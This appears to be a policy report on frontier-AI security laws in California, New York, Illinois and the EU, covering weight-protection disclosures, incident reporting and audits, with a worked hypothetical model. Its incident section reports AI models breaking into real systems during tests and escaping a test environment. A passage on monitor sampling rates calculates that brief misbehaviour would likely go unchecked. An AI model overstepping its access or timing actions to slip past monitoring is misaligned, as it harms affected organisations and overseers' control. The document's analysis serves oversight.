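The state frameworks are documents for managing "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines which dangers a developer has to assess. The threshold of harm is the same as in the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident), and the model must also have done one of a few specified things. A cyberattack counts only if it is "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law firm O'Melveny reads the cyber clause the same way and calls the covered risks "a narrow set".

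The clause therefore does not cover a hack that a person directs with AI help, even if the hack blacks out a region. The other two clauses, on weapons of mass destruction and on models that evade control, would not normally cover it either. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

Many of the recorded attacks are hard to classify because the statutes don't define "meaningful" oversight. The French-speaking activist personally directed a campaign, which looks like meaningful oversight. The agents that collected login tokens for a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate had almost no oversight, and the Chinese operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 falls somewhere between the two. None of these attacks came near the threshold for harm, but a developer assessing a larger version of any of them would have to decide whether it counts under the statutes.

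The clause fits the tests in which a model attacks a cyber range alone, but it leaves out most uplift to human attackers, so it is a poor guide to which models need the best protection from theft. It is reasonable as a rule about blame, since one can argue that a person who directs a hack is already committing a crime and that lawmakers did not want developers to answer for every misuse of a general tool.

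A developer has to describe how it protects unreleased weights even if its model cannot hack at all, so this duty does not depend directly on the cyber clause. But the clause affects how the rest of the framework defines when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection.

The EU Code's category, which Kodama and Chen list as "cyber offense", is wider than SB 53's "autonomous cyberattacks", and signatories must consider it for every covered model. The Code's incident rules also cover harm that a model led to "directly or indirectly". A developer subject to both regimes would do best to assess human-directed attacks once, using the European definition, and use the results everywhere.

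### Heron under the four regimes

Suppose the company training Heron does so in 2027. It earned $450 million in 2026, and a subsidiary it controls earned another $150 million. Heron has 2 trillion parameters and trains on 7.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, if every parameter is active:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (7.5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25

Heron's pre-training alone falls just under the state threshold, but post-training adds 3 × 10^25 operations and pushes the total over it, to 1.2 × 10^26. Because SB 53 counts the computation a developer intends to use, Heron is a frontier developer from the start of the run. Its subsidiary's revenue brings their combined revenue to $600 million, which makes Heron a large frontier developer.

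In California, the company therefore needs a published framework while Heron is still in training. Giving the NSA access on 1 April does not count as deployment, because the purpose is evaluation. The trusted partners who get access on 1 May will use Heron to secure their own systems, which probably counts as deployment. If so, the company must publish a transparency report on Heron's risks by 1 May, six weeks before the public launch on 15 June.

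If one of those partners is a bank in Buffalo, Heron will be operating partly in New York from 1 May. The company needs to have its disclosure statement on file there by then, and its framework has to describe its security in detail. Illinois will also require a disclosure statement before anyone uses Heron there, but it won't require a framework until January 2028, when the Californian framework should largely meet the requirement.

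Heron is 12 times over the European threshold. If the company signs the Code and launches in the EU on 15 June, it must adopt its framework by 1 June and show it to the AI Office within five business days. The report on Heron is due at launch, though the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and provides an interim version.

A single violation could cost the company at most $1 million in California, about 0.17% of its revenue. The European maximum would be around $18 million. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum rises to $600 million, while California's stays at $1 million.

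### Who falls outside

If the Heron company sold its subsidiary before 2026, its revenue would fall below $500 million and it would not have to publish a security framework in any of the three states. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about Heron, such as its release date and intended uses, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers. The threshold counts revenue but not funding, so a laboratory that has raised billions and sold nothing could train the world's strongest model without having to describe its security. The EU's Code offers small firms simpler ways to comply, but Article 55 still applies to them.

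Companies that decline to sign the Code, such as Meta, remain subject to Article 55. They don't have to write a Security Goal, but they must show by other means that their protection is adequate, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's warning, in its guidelines, that such companies may face more requests for information and model access.

The laws have little practical effect on foreign developers of open-weight models. Attackers using ARTEX preferred these developers' models. The laws don't exempt developers by nationality, and New York's wording could cover a Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan. But a fine is hard to collect from a company with no American assets, and a duty to protect weights has little point once anyone can download them.

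The thresholds will also cover less as training becomes more efficient. If better methods keep halving the computation needed every eight months, a model that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2026 will take an eighth of that two years later:

10^26 / 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

That is far below the state threshold and barely above the European one. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions.

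## What a security disclosure should say and what it should withhold

The state laws require a large developer to describe how it protects its unreleased weights, but they let the company decide what a good description contains. An earlier federal order was more specific about what developers had to report, but it kept their reports from the public.

### The first official list

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report on:

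- their current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections that kept the training process intact "against sophisticated threats"
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which specialists probe a model for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that the state laws later used. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, so one running at its theoretical maximum would reach the model threshold in:

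10^26 / 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs reach only part of that speed, so they would take several weeks. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports which companies could train a covered model, whether or not those companies had started.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it knew about on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have notified BIS in the middle of January, April, July and October of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would then have sent questions on at least the order's topics, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds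 and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about eight weeks of one person's time per company.

Under the timetable, if the company behind Heron began training in January 2027, it would have had to mention the run in its notice of 15 October 2026. BIS could have had a description of the defences by the end of the year, before the first checkpoint existed. Under the current order, the company decides whether to approach the government, and it doesn't have to describe how it guards the weights.

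The rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The January 2024 survey was probably the only time the government used the list.

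BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial support for the military, so it justified its questions partly by the need to know which models were secure enough for defence products. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, told contractors that the government might use the answers to choose models for those products. That use would have given companies a commercial reason to sound secure.

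The list also had gaps. "Sophisticated threats" could mean a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Companies had to report the measures they had taken, but not where those measures didn't apply. The red-team results mainly concerned what the model could do, and a company could supply them without having hired anyone to try to steal the weights. The list was better than later state laws in one respect, because it covered who possessed the weights as well as how the developer protected them.

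### What a useful disclosure contains

A disclosure should let a reader work out which thefts the company expects to stop and which it does not. To do that, it has to say what the company is protecting, because "our models" might mean only the products on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic had already solved internally, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A disclosure that covered only released models would leave out the model a thief would probably want most, as well as checkpoints, research methods and training data.

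The company should then name the attackers it expects to stop and those it doesn't. It should do this separately for theft and tampering, because a gang that couldn't copy two terabytes of weights might still plant 250 poisoned documents.

Most disclosures list controls, but the exceptions to a control can matter more than the control. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It had not noticed that traffic from its human feedback vendors had run without the biological filters since May 2025. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report, puts the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges over eleven months. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the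 transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Anthropic presumably believed its February description, which was wrong for this traffic, so a disclosure should also explain how the company looks for exceptions it doesn't know about.

A reader needs to know who attacked the system in a security test, for how long, from what starting position and with what result. The statement "We regularly conduct penetration tests" omits whether the testers got in.

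A disclosure should cover partners and cloud hosts because some of them hold the weights and others have access to the models. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, and rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But a disclosure that described only Anthropic's own offices and servers would have omitted this route.

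Finally, the company should say what has changed since its last report, including anything that has become weaker. Anthropic's policy is to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and each can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. A reader may therefore be relying on a seven-month-old description by the time the next report appears. The 2024 rule would have given officials an update every three months.

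### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and describes the company as of 15 July. An appendix deals with the security of the weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic names ten controls there:

- limits on outgoing data
- two-person approval for access to weights
- lists of approved software
- hardware login keys
- approval of individual devices
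- restrictions on where cloud storage can be
- hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts
- separated networks
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive requests from unapproved locations.

Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six.

The appendix is clearest about which attackers are in scope. It still uses the ASL-3 scope, which excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together new zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of defending against these attackers. This is plausible, but Anthropic can hardly know its rivals' defences in detail, and readers can't check the claim.

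A reader can also compare the appendix with Anthropic's May 2025 description, which claimed protection against "non-state threat actors", and thezvi complains that weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3" fifteen months and several much stronger models later. Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder because it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences, and theft becomes more attractive as the company closes the easier ways of using its models without safeguards.

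Readers learn much less from the ten names about how good the protection is. Under "limits on outgoing data", transferring Heron's weights out could take two days or 20 years. The names also don't show how many people can ask for access, whether every cluster has all ten controls, or whether an outside team has tried to defeat them. None of the ten controls checks training data, so the list offers little reassurance about poisoning.

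The redactions make even the list uncertain. A reader interested in one control, such as two-person approval, knows only that it has a 60% chance of having a hidden caveat. That caveat might be trivial, such as a delay in bringing one small office into line, or it might exempt one of the cloud providers from the control. Still, a reader who knows that six of the ten controls have caveats is better informed than one who sees ten controls with no sign that anything is missing.

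Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic was much more precise. It gave the rates at which other AI models check its staff's internal use of AI, including a rate of 0.2% for one broad class of requests in which a model uses tools. If the sampling is random, the chance that the monitor looks at least once at an agent that makes *n* such requests is:

1 − 0.998^*n*

That comes to 18% for 100 requests and 86% for 1,000. The monitor might still miss a problem in a request it checks, but an outsider can see that a short burst of bad behaviour would probably go unexamined. Anthropic withheld the simple ways of switching the monitoring off because it did not want them to appear in search results or in training data for future models. It could treat weight security similarly, publishing how much each control covers and withholding how to get round it.

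### Helping attackers or informing readers

The case for withholding detail is that a thorough account of a company's defences also helps attackers plan how to get past them. An attacker who knows what level of activity triggers an alert can stay just below it. One who knows which security products a company uses can buy the same ones and practise on them. AI makes this worse, because an AI agent can check a long public document against a list of known flaws in minutes. Some details also stay useful to attackers for years, since a company can't simply move a data centre once its weak points are published.

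A reader learns nothing from a security claim so vague that it can't be wrong. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defence that works only while it is secret may fail as soon as an employee leaves for a rival. Secrecy reliably keeps details from customers, officials and the public, but it works least well against the attackers who matter most, because a state with an agent inside the company can read the internal documents.

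Kerckhoffs's principle applies better to a cipher than to a company, because designers can finish a cipher before publishing it, whereas a company's network always has unclosed gaps. Even a state attacker may need weeks to find such a gap and might be detected while looking. The company therefore has good reason to withhold details of a gap until it has closed it, but little reason to keep them secret after that.

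A company can settle much of the argument over what to disclose by asking whether each detail would help an attacker more than a reader. The number of people who can copy the weights is very useful to a reader but of little use to a thief, who would need their names. A firewall's model number is much more useful to an attacker than to a reader. Exceptions to the company's security rules are the hardest case because both readers and attackers want to know about them. The company can publish how many there are, how serious they are and when it expects to fix them, without saying where they are.

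The company still decides what to leave out, and it has motives besides security. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting intellectual property, keeping the public safe and protecting people's privacy. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, though the justification will often be "very high-level". The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", without giving its subject. The August report contained a lot of bad news that Anthropic did not have to publish. thezvi thought better of the company after reading it, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which no public document can prove.

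### A summary, an annex and an outside reader

A developer can write one full account and give different readers different amounts of it. The public gets a summary, officials get a confidential annex as well, and an independent expert reads everything and reports publicly on whether the summary is fair. The material could be divided roughly like this:

| Element | Public summary | Confidential annex |
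|---|---|---|
| Assets | Kinds of asset covered, including checkpoints and unreleased models | Number and location of copies |
| Attackers | Those in and out of scope, for theft and for tampering | Suspected attempts by particular groups |
| Controls | What each one does and how much it covers | Products, settings and alarm thresholds |
| Exceptions | How many, how serious, and when the company will fix them | Which systems they affect and how someone could exploit them |
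| Tests | Who tested, for how long, from what starting point, and whether they got through | The testers' full report |
| Partners and hosts | Which companies hold weights, and what standard they must meet | Each partner's known weaknesses |
| Changes | What has become stronger or weaker | Details of unfinished work |

The EU's Code already gives officials far more information than it gives the public. The 2024 American rule would have done the same, under a section of the Defense Production Act that forbids publishing companies' answers unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Officials must then protect what they receive. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. One option might be for companies to keep the most dangerous pages and let officials read them on site.

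Anthropic has tried using an outside reader. For its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), it showed all the redacted text to METR, the research non-profit, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In 2026 METR used non-public material to help it review part of the February Risk Report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. That section was about automated research, not security, but the review shows that an outsider can read confidential material and still disagree with the company in public.

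Under Anthropic's current policy for a full review, the reviewer receives a version with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer considers whether the stated reasons for the public redactions are sound, and whether any of the redactions bear on a disagreement with the company. A reviewer who had read the six hidden caveats could therefore write that two of them cast doubt on whether the controls would stop a criminal gang, without revealing which two. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

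The policy requires such a review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic did not think its models had crossed that threshold in August. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review anyway, but thezvi notes that it had not done so. The policy therefore did not oblige Anthropic to show the six caveats to any outside reviewer.

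The policy also calls for reviewers with experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. Someone with that background may not be able to judge whether a network is well defended. Anthropic can split a review among several experts, and it should assign the weight-security appendix to someone who has worked as a penetration tester.

### Making a vague sentence checkable

A typical sentence in a security disclosure might read:

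> We protect our model weights with industry-leading security, including strict access controls.

The Heron company could write instead:

> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, copying a Heron checkpoint out of our training cluster required a second employee's approval. The one exception was a maintenance tool that allowed copying without approval until we removed it on 12 February. Twenty-two employees could request a copy, and they made nine copies. In March an outside tester with an ordinary engineer's account spent 15 working days trying to make a copy without approval, and failed.

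An auditor could compare the nine copies with the access logs and ask the tester what happened. A former employee who knew of a second tool could report it. A thief would learn from the disclosure that the company uses two-person approval, which is common, and that it once had a gap, now closed. The names of the 22 employees and the workings of the approval system would go in the annex.

The new version also shows the limits of the test. One professional working for three weeks is close to RAND's OC2 attacker, although the tester started with an insider's account. The result supports a claim about lone professionals, but it provides little evidence about a syndicate with ten people and several months, and almost no evidence about a state.

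## Reporting security incidents to governments

A developer's published account of its security becomes outdated when someone breaches its defences, and officials may learn of the breach only if the developer tells them. California and the EU already require developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. But the three state laws do not require a developer to report the theft of its best model's weights unless the theft leads to death or injury.

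### What counts as an incident

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
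- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception by the model is the only item on the list that counts as an incident before any harm has occurred, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same list, and so does Illinois.

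A thief can copy a model's weights in a weekend, but any resulting death might occur months later or not at all. If an intelligence service used a stolen model only to read foreign ministries' email, the theft would never have to be reported in any of the three states.

One argument for a narrow definition of a security incident is that large companies face attempted break-ins constantly, and an office that received a report on each one would soon stop reading them. That is a good reason to leave out failed logins but a weak one to leave out completed thefts of model weights, which should be rare.

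California's whistleblower rules also contain a wider definition, which, in the version FindLaw reproduces, includes a theft of weights that causes only damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees have special protection if they speak up, but it does not change what the company must report.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a theft of model weights need not injure anyone to be reportable. Kodama and Chen list "serious cybersecurity breach, including model weight exfiltration" as a separate category. European officials could therefore receive a report about a theft from a Californian company when California's officials do not.

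Two bills in Congress would also cover thefts that have hurt nobody. The July text of the House's FRONTIER Act covers the same four kinds of event as California's law, but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause injury. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also cover attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success, and near misses that the developer escaped by luck rather than through its own safeguards.

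Moran's bill would also require a developer to report that a model could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure, if the danger to national security or public safety was serious enough. A result like GPT-6.2 Astra's on the Zero Energy range would probably qualify, although nobody outside the test was attacked. The Commerce Department would first have up to 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers.

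### Deadlines and when they start

| Rule | What starts the clock | Normal deadline | If there is an imminent danger to life | Who receives the normal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
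| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| EU Code, in force | The developer becomes aware | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No separate deadline | EU AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (proposed) | Enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours | Commerce Department |
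| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | The developer knows or reasonably believes | 7 days | Sooner, as the department decides | Commerce Department |

In the three states, the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but does not define that word. A company could argue that it had at first discovered only odd network traffic, and that the 15 days began weeks later, when its investigators confirmed the incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) makes this argument harder, because its 72 hours can begin once the company has the facts, even if it has not yet concluded that an incident occurred. The Illinois General Assembly used the same test.

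According to ALLAI, the Code requires a developer to report an infrastructure disruption if it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. But act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the category as "serious and irreversible" disruption. A blackout that engineers fix the same day might therefore not count, though a cautious developer would still report it.

The penalties for failing to report differ widely. In California, a large developer that does not report an incident can be fined up to $1 million. Moran's bill would treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence with a penalty of up to $2 million, so a month's delay in reporting could cost up to $60 million.

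### The incidents of 2026

None of the best-known incidents of 2026 caused a reported death or injury, so state law requires reporting them only if a model deceived its developer.

In April, contractors used a vendor's key to reach Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models, according to Anthropic's August Risk Report. They did not get the weights, and no model deceived anyone, so the access falls outside all four of California's categories. It is debatable whether this was a "serious" breach under the EU Code. The two federal bills probably don't cover it, because their security provisions concern weights. Moran's definition of weights includes "other internal artifacts" that let someone operate a model, but an access key is not normally part of the model. This gap matters because two weeks with a powerful hacking model could do a lot of damage.

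OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Of the year's incidents, this is the most likely to fit the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have given OpenAI five days to report it. Whether it was reportable under SB 53 depends on how the models got out of their test environment, because a model can get past its developer's controls without using "deceptive techniques", a phrase the statute doesn't define. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, loss of control alone would have made the incident reportable.

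Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, covers the other cases. On 30 July the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside organisation's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In all these tests, the models ran without their cyber safeguards so that the testers could measure their full ability.

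Anthropic's early view was that the models had convinced themselves that real systems were simulated, and had pursued their task recklessly. If so, they did not deceive their developer, and SB 53 did not require a report. But Anthropic had not finished its analysis, and under SB 53 the developer makes this judgement about its own model. Anthropic's August post doesn't mention a report to any government.

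Moran's bill covers a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems, except for behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. These tests were designed to provoke break-ins, but only into invented targets. A developer might claim the exception, but it would also have to show that the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in ordinary use. That would be hard if the model had just attacked a real system.

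The UK AISI case raises a different problem, because state law requires the developer to report even when someone else is running the model. The developer therefore depends on the tester to tell it promptly. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices, including live monitoring that alerts a person and stops the test if a model goes out of bounds. The published list sets no deadline for telling Anthropic about an incident.

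The way Anthropic found its three incidents is the best argument for sharing reports. It started looking in July because OpenAI had disclosed incidents of its own. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward, although it monitored some high-risk tests live. If OpenAI had reported only to one government office, in confidence, Anthropic might not have known there was anything to look for.

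### A suspected theft, hour by hour

Suppose someone steals Heron's weights in July 2027, a month after its public launch. Heron has users in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and its developer has signed the Code. The thief has an engineer's login and keeps only 4 bits of each weight, which makes a 1-terabyte file. The cluster limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, so the copy takes about 28 hours. The table includes the two federal bills as if Congress had passed them and they covered Heron.

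| Time | What the company knows | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 9 July, 22:00 | Nothing; the copying begins | Nothing |
| Sunday 11 July, 02:00 | Nothing; the copying ends | Nothing |
| Monday 12 July, 09:00 (hour 0) | A server sent about a terabyte to an unknown address over the weekend | Nothing yet, but it should note the time and preserve its logs |
| 11:00 (hour 2) | The server had access to Heron's weights | Probably nothing yet |
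| 15:00 (hour 6) | The engineer's account read all the weights on Friday night, while the engineer was on holiday | The EU's five days begin, as would the 72 hours and seven days in the federal bills. Nothing under state law |
| Tuesday 13 July, 09:00 (hour 24) | Someone stole the engineer's login; nobody knows who, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy | No 24-hour report, because the company knows of no imminent danger to life |
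| Thursday 15 July (day 3) | No change | A report under the FRONTIER Act's July text, by 15:00 |
| Saturday 17 July (day 5) | The thief's route through the network | An initial report to the AI Office |
| Monday 19 July (day 7) | No change | A report under the AI Incident Reporting Act |
| Sunday 1 August (day 20) | Hackers have shut down a hospital group's computers and a patient has died, but nothing connects this to Heron | Nothing new |
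| Wednesday 4 August, 10:00 (day 23) | Investigators have found a copy of Heron on the hackers' server, with a list of other hospitals | All the state clocks begin, as does the EU's clock for a death |
| Thursday 5 August, 10:00 (day 24) | No change | A report to a suitable authority, because more patients are in danger |
| Saturday 7 August, 10:00 (day 26) | Which flaw the hackers used | Reports to New York and to both Illinois offices |
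| Saturday 14 August (day 33) | The hospitals' systems are working again | A report on the death to the AI Office, and an update on the theft |
| Thursday 19 August (day 38) | No change | A report to California |

For more than three weeks, the company does not have to report the incident to the three states. It could voluntarily call the FBI on the first afternoon, and its lawyers might well advise it to. A single call to the FBI on 5 August might satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three states.

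The company could still dispute whether it had to file the state reports in August. The theft has to "result in" the death, and the company might argue that the hackers would have got into the hospital with a free model. The EU's two-day deadline also may not apply, because the hospitals' systems came back. If it did, the report would be due on 6 August. European officials would then expect updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

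### Why reports come late

The timetable depends on the log entry that the company finds at hour 6. Without it, the company would know only that a terabyte of data had left its systems, which could have been test data. It might not reasonably believe that the weights had been stolen until the copy turned up on 4 August. The European report on the theft would then be due on 9 August, 23 days after the original deadline of 17 July. A company with poor logs therefore gets more time to report than one with good logs. Missing records are a realistic problem, as Anthropic found with its vendors' unfiltered traffic.

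A patient thief could delay discovery much longer. All of these deadlines run from when the developer knows of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so a theft that goes unnoticed for two years would also go unreported for two years, even if the deadlines were shorter.

Governments use different forms, which makes the first days after an incident harder for developers. California, New York and Illinois ask for much the same information: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The European Commission has a separate form, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates to 4 November 2025. On that form, a developer can send an incomplete first report if it records what is missing, but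 later reports have to explain the root cause and the chain of events. Moran's bill would add a fifth form, with questions about the suspected attacker and the route of attack.

A single federal form could satisfy all three states, since each can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Moran's bill, with its seven-day deadline, would probably qualify in California, which allows 15 days, but not in New York or Illinois, which allow 72 hours. The deadlines in the July text of the FRONTIER Act match those of New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits, which the July text does.

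### What officials can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services has to review each developer's report. According to the reporting section that CounselStack reproduces, the office or the attorney general may then send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The section doesn't let the office order a developer to fix anything. New York's office can share reports more freely, with any other governmental body. The EU AI Office has the most power, because it can respond to a report by demanding information or access to the model, or by ordering a recall.

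To encourage franker reports, Moran's bill would limit how officials could use them. No government could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. If the Heron company reported that the thief succeeded because an engineer had switched off two-person approval, California could not use that report to fine the company for breaking its own published framework, though it could still act on evidence obtained independently. The Commerce Department could use the report to reduce a danger to the public and pass it to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It would also have to inform congressional leaders within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing.

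None of these rules gives a hospital or power company a right to a warning. Infrastructure operators are not on California's list of recipients, so a private utility would hear about a stolen model only if an agency such as CISA chose to tell it. New York's wording might cover a water system that a city owns, but not a private one. The EU Code requires developers to tell their customers how to report incidents, which helps a developer learn about incidents from a hospital but doesn't help the hospital learn about them from the developer.

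A warning on 12 July would have been vague, because nobody knew who had Heron or what they wanted. Even so, the hospitals could have patched sooner, put more staff on watch at night and used Heron themselves to look for flaws. Officials could have sent the warning without naming the company or explaining how the thief got in.

The public will see very little of what companies report, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states. CalMatters (2025) adds that companies may redact what they claim as trade secrets even from the versions that California's legislators receive. Each state will instead publish an annual report with anonymised totals or send one to its leaders. New York's first is due on 1 January 2028 and Illinois's a year later. Because so few companies train frontier models, an office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep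 a company anonymous.

California's report comes first and is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report could accurately show no critical safety incidents for a year in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, because SB 53 may not have required anyone to report those break-ins.

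## Checking whether the protections are real

The Heron company's improved disclosure described a maintenance tool that let engineers copy checkpoints without a second person's approval, and gave the date when the company removed it. Suppose instead that the company forgot about the tool and never removed it. Its claim that every copy needs a second approval would then be false, though nobody would be lying. A regulator or customer can check the claim in five main ways, listed from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The costs given are rough estimates.

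| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it can show | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | None | Days of one person's time | Which attackers and assets the company leaves out | Anything the company doesn't know or won't publish |
| Interviews | Current or former staff who will talk | Weeks | Gaps between the rules and daily habits | People who are loyal, afraid or mistaken |
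| Certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Records of the systems in scope | Tens of thousands of dollars or more, and months of preparation | That routine controls exist and operate | Systems out of scope, and skilled attackers |
| Audit with access | Settings, logs and unredacted reports | Several specialists for months | Whether a particular claim is true | Activity that nobody logged |
| Authorised attack | Permission, and sometimes an insider's account | $10,000 to imitate one professional, $10 million for a state group | That a route to the weights exists | Routes the testers did not try or may not use |

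### From reading to attacking

Reading a company's disclosures is most useful when someone compares them. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed the same ten security controls as its August report, but with only one visible redaction, attached to two-person approval. A reader of both reports can guess that two-person approval is among the six controls whose caveats Anthropic hid in August. A second disclosure doesn't always add evidence, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California law and its public summary under the EU Code.

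A report can't disclose a problem that its writers don't know they have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's later admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

Interviews might reveal Heron's forgotten tool, because an engineer who repairs the cluster may use it every week and see nothing odd in it. But the company usually chooses who is interviewed, and most employees know only their own area of work. Outsiders sometimes know more. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had used a stolen key to access Mythos Preview.

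Companies often answer security questions with a certificate or an accountant's report. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. For ISO 27001, an outside body checks that the company has a system for assessing its security risks and choosing controls. The company largely decides which of its systems either check covers, and neither standard specifies what kind of attacker the controls must stop.

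An examiner checking Heron's claim would probably take a sample of copying requests and look for the second approval. Every request would have one, but the sample would miss copies made with the forgotten tool, because they never generated a request. Anthropic described an aim rather than a test result when it wrote in February that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI.

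An auditor with full access can instead start from the storage logs and look for an approval to match each large read of a checkpoint. Any unmatched reads would lead the auditor to the tool. Access also gives a reviewer some influence. After critically reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match.

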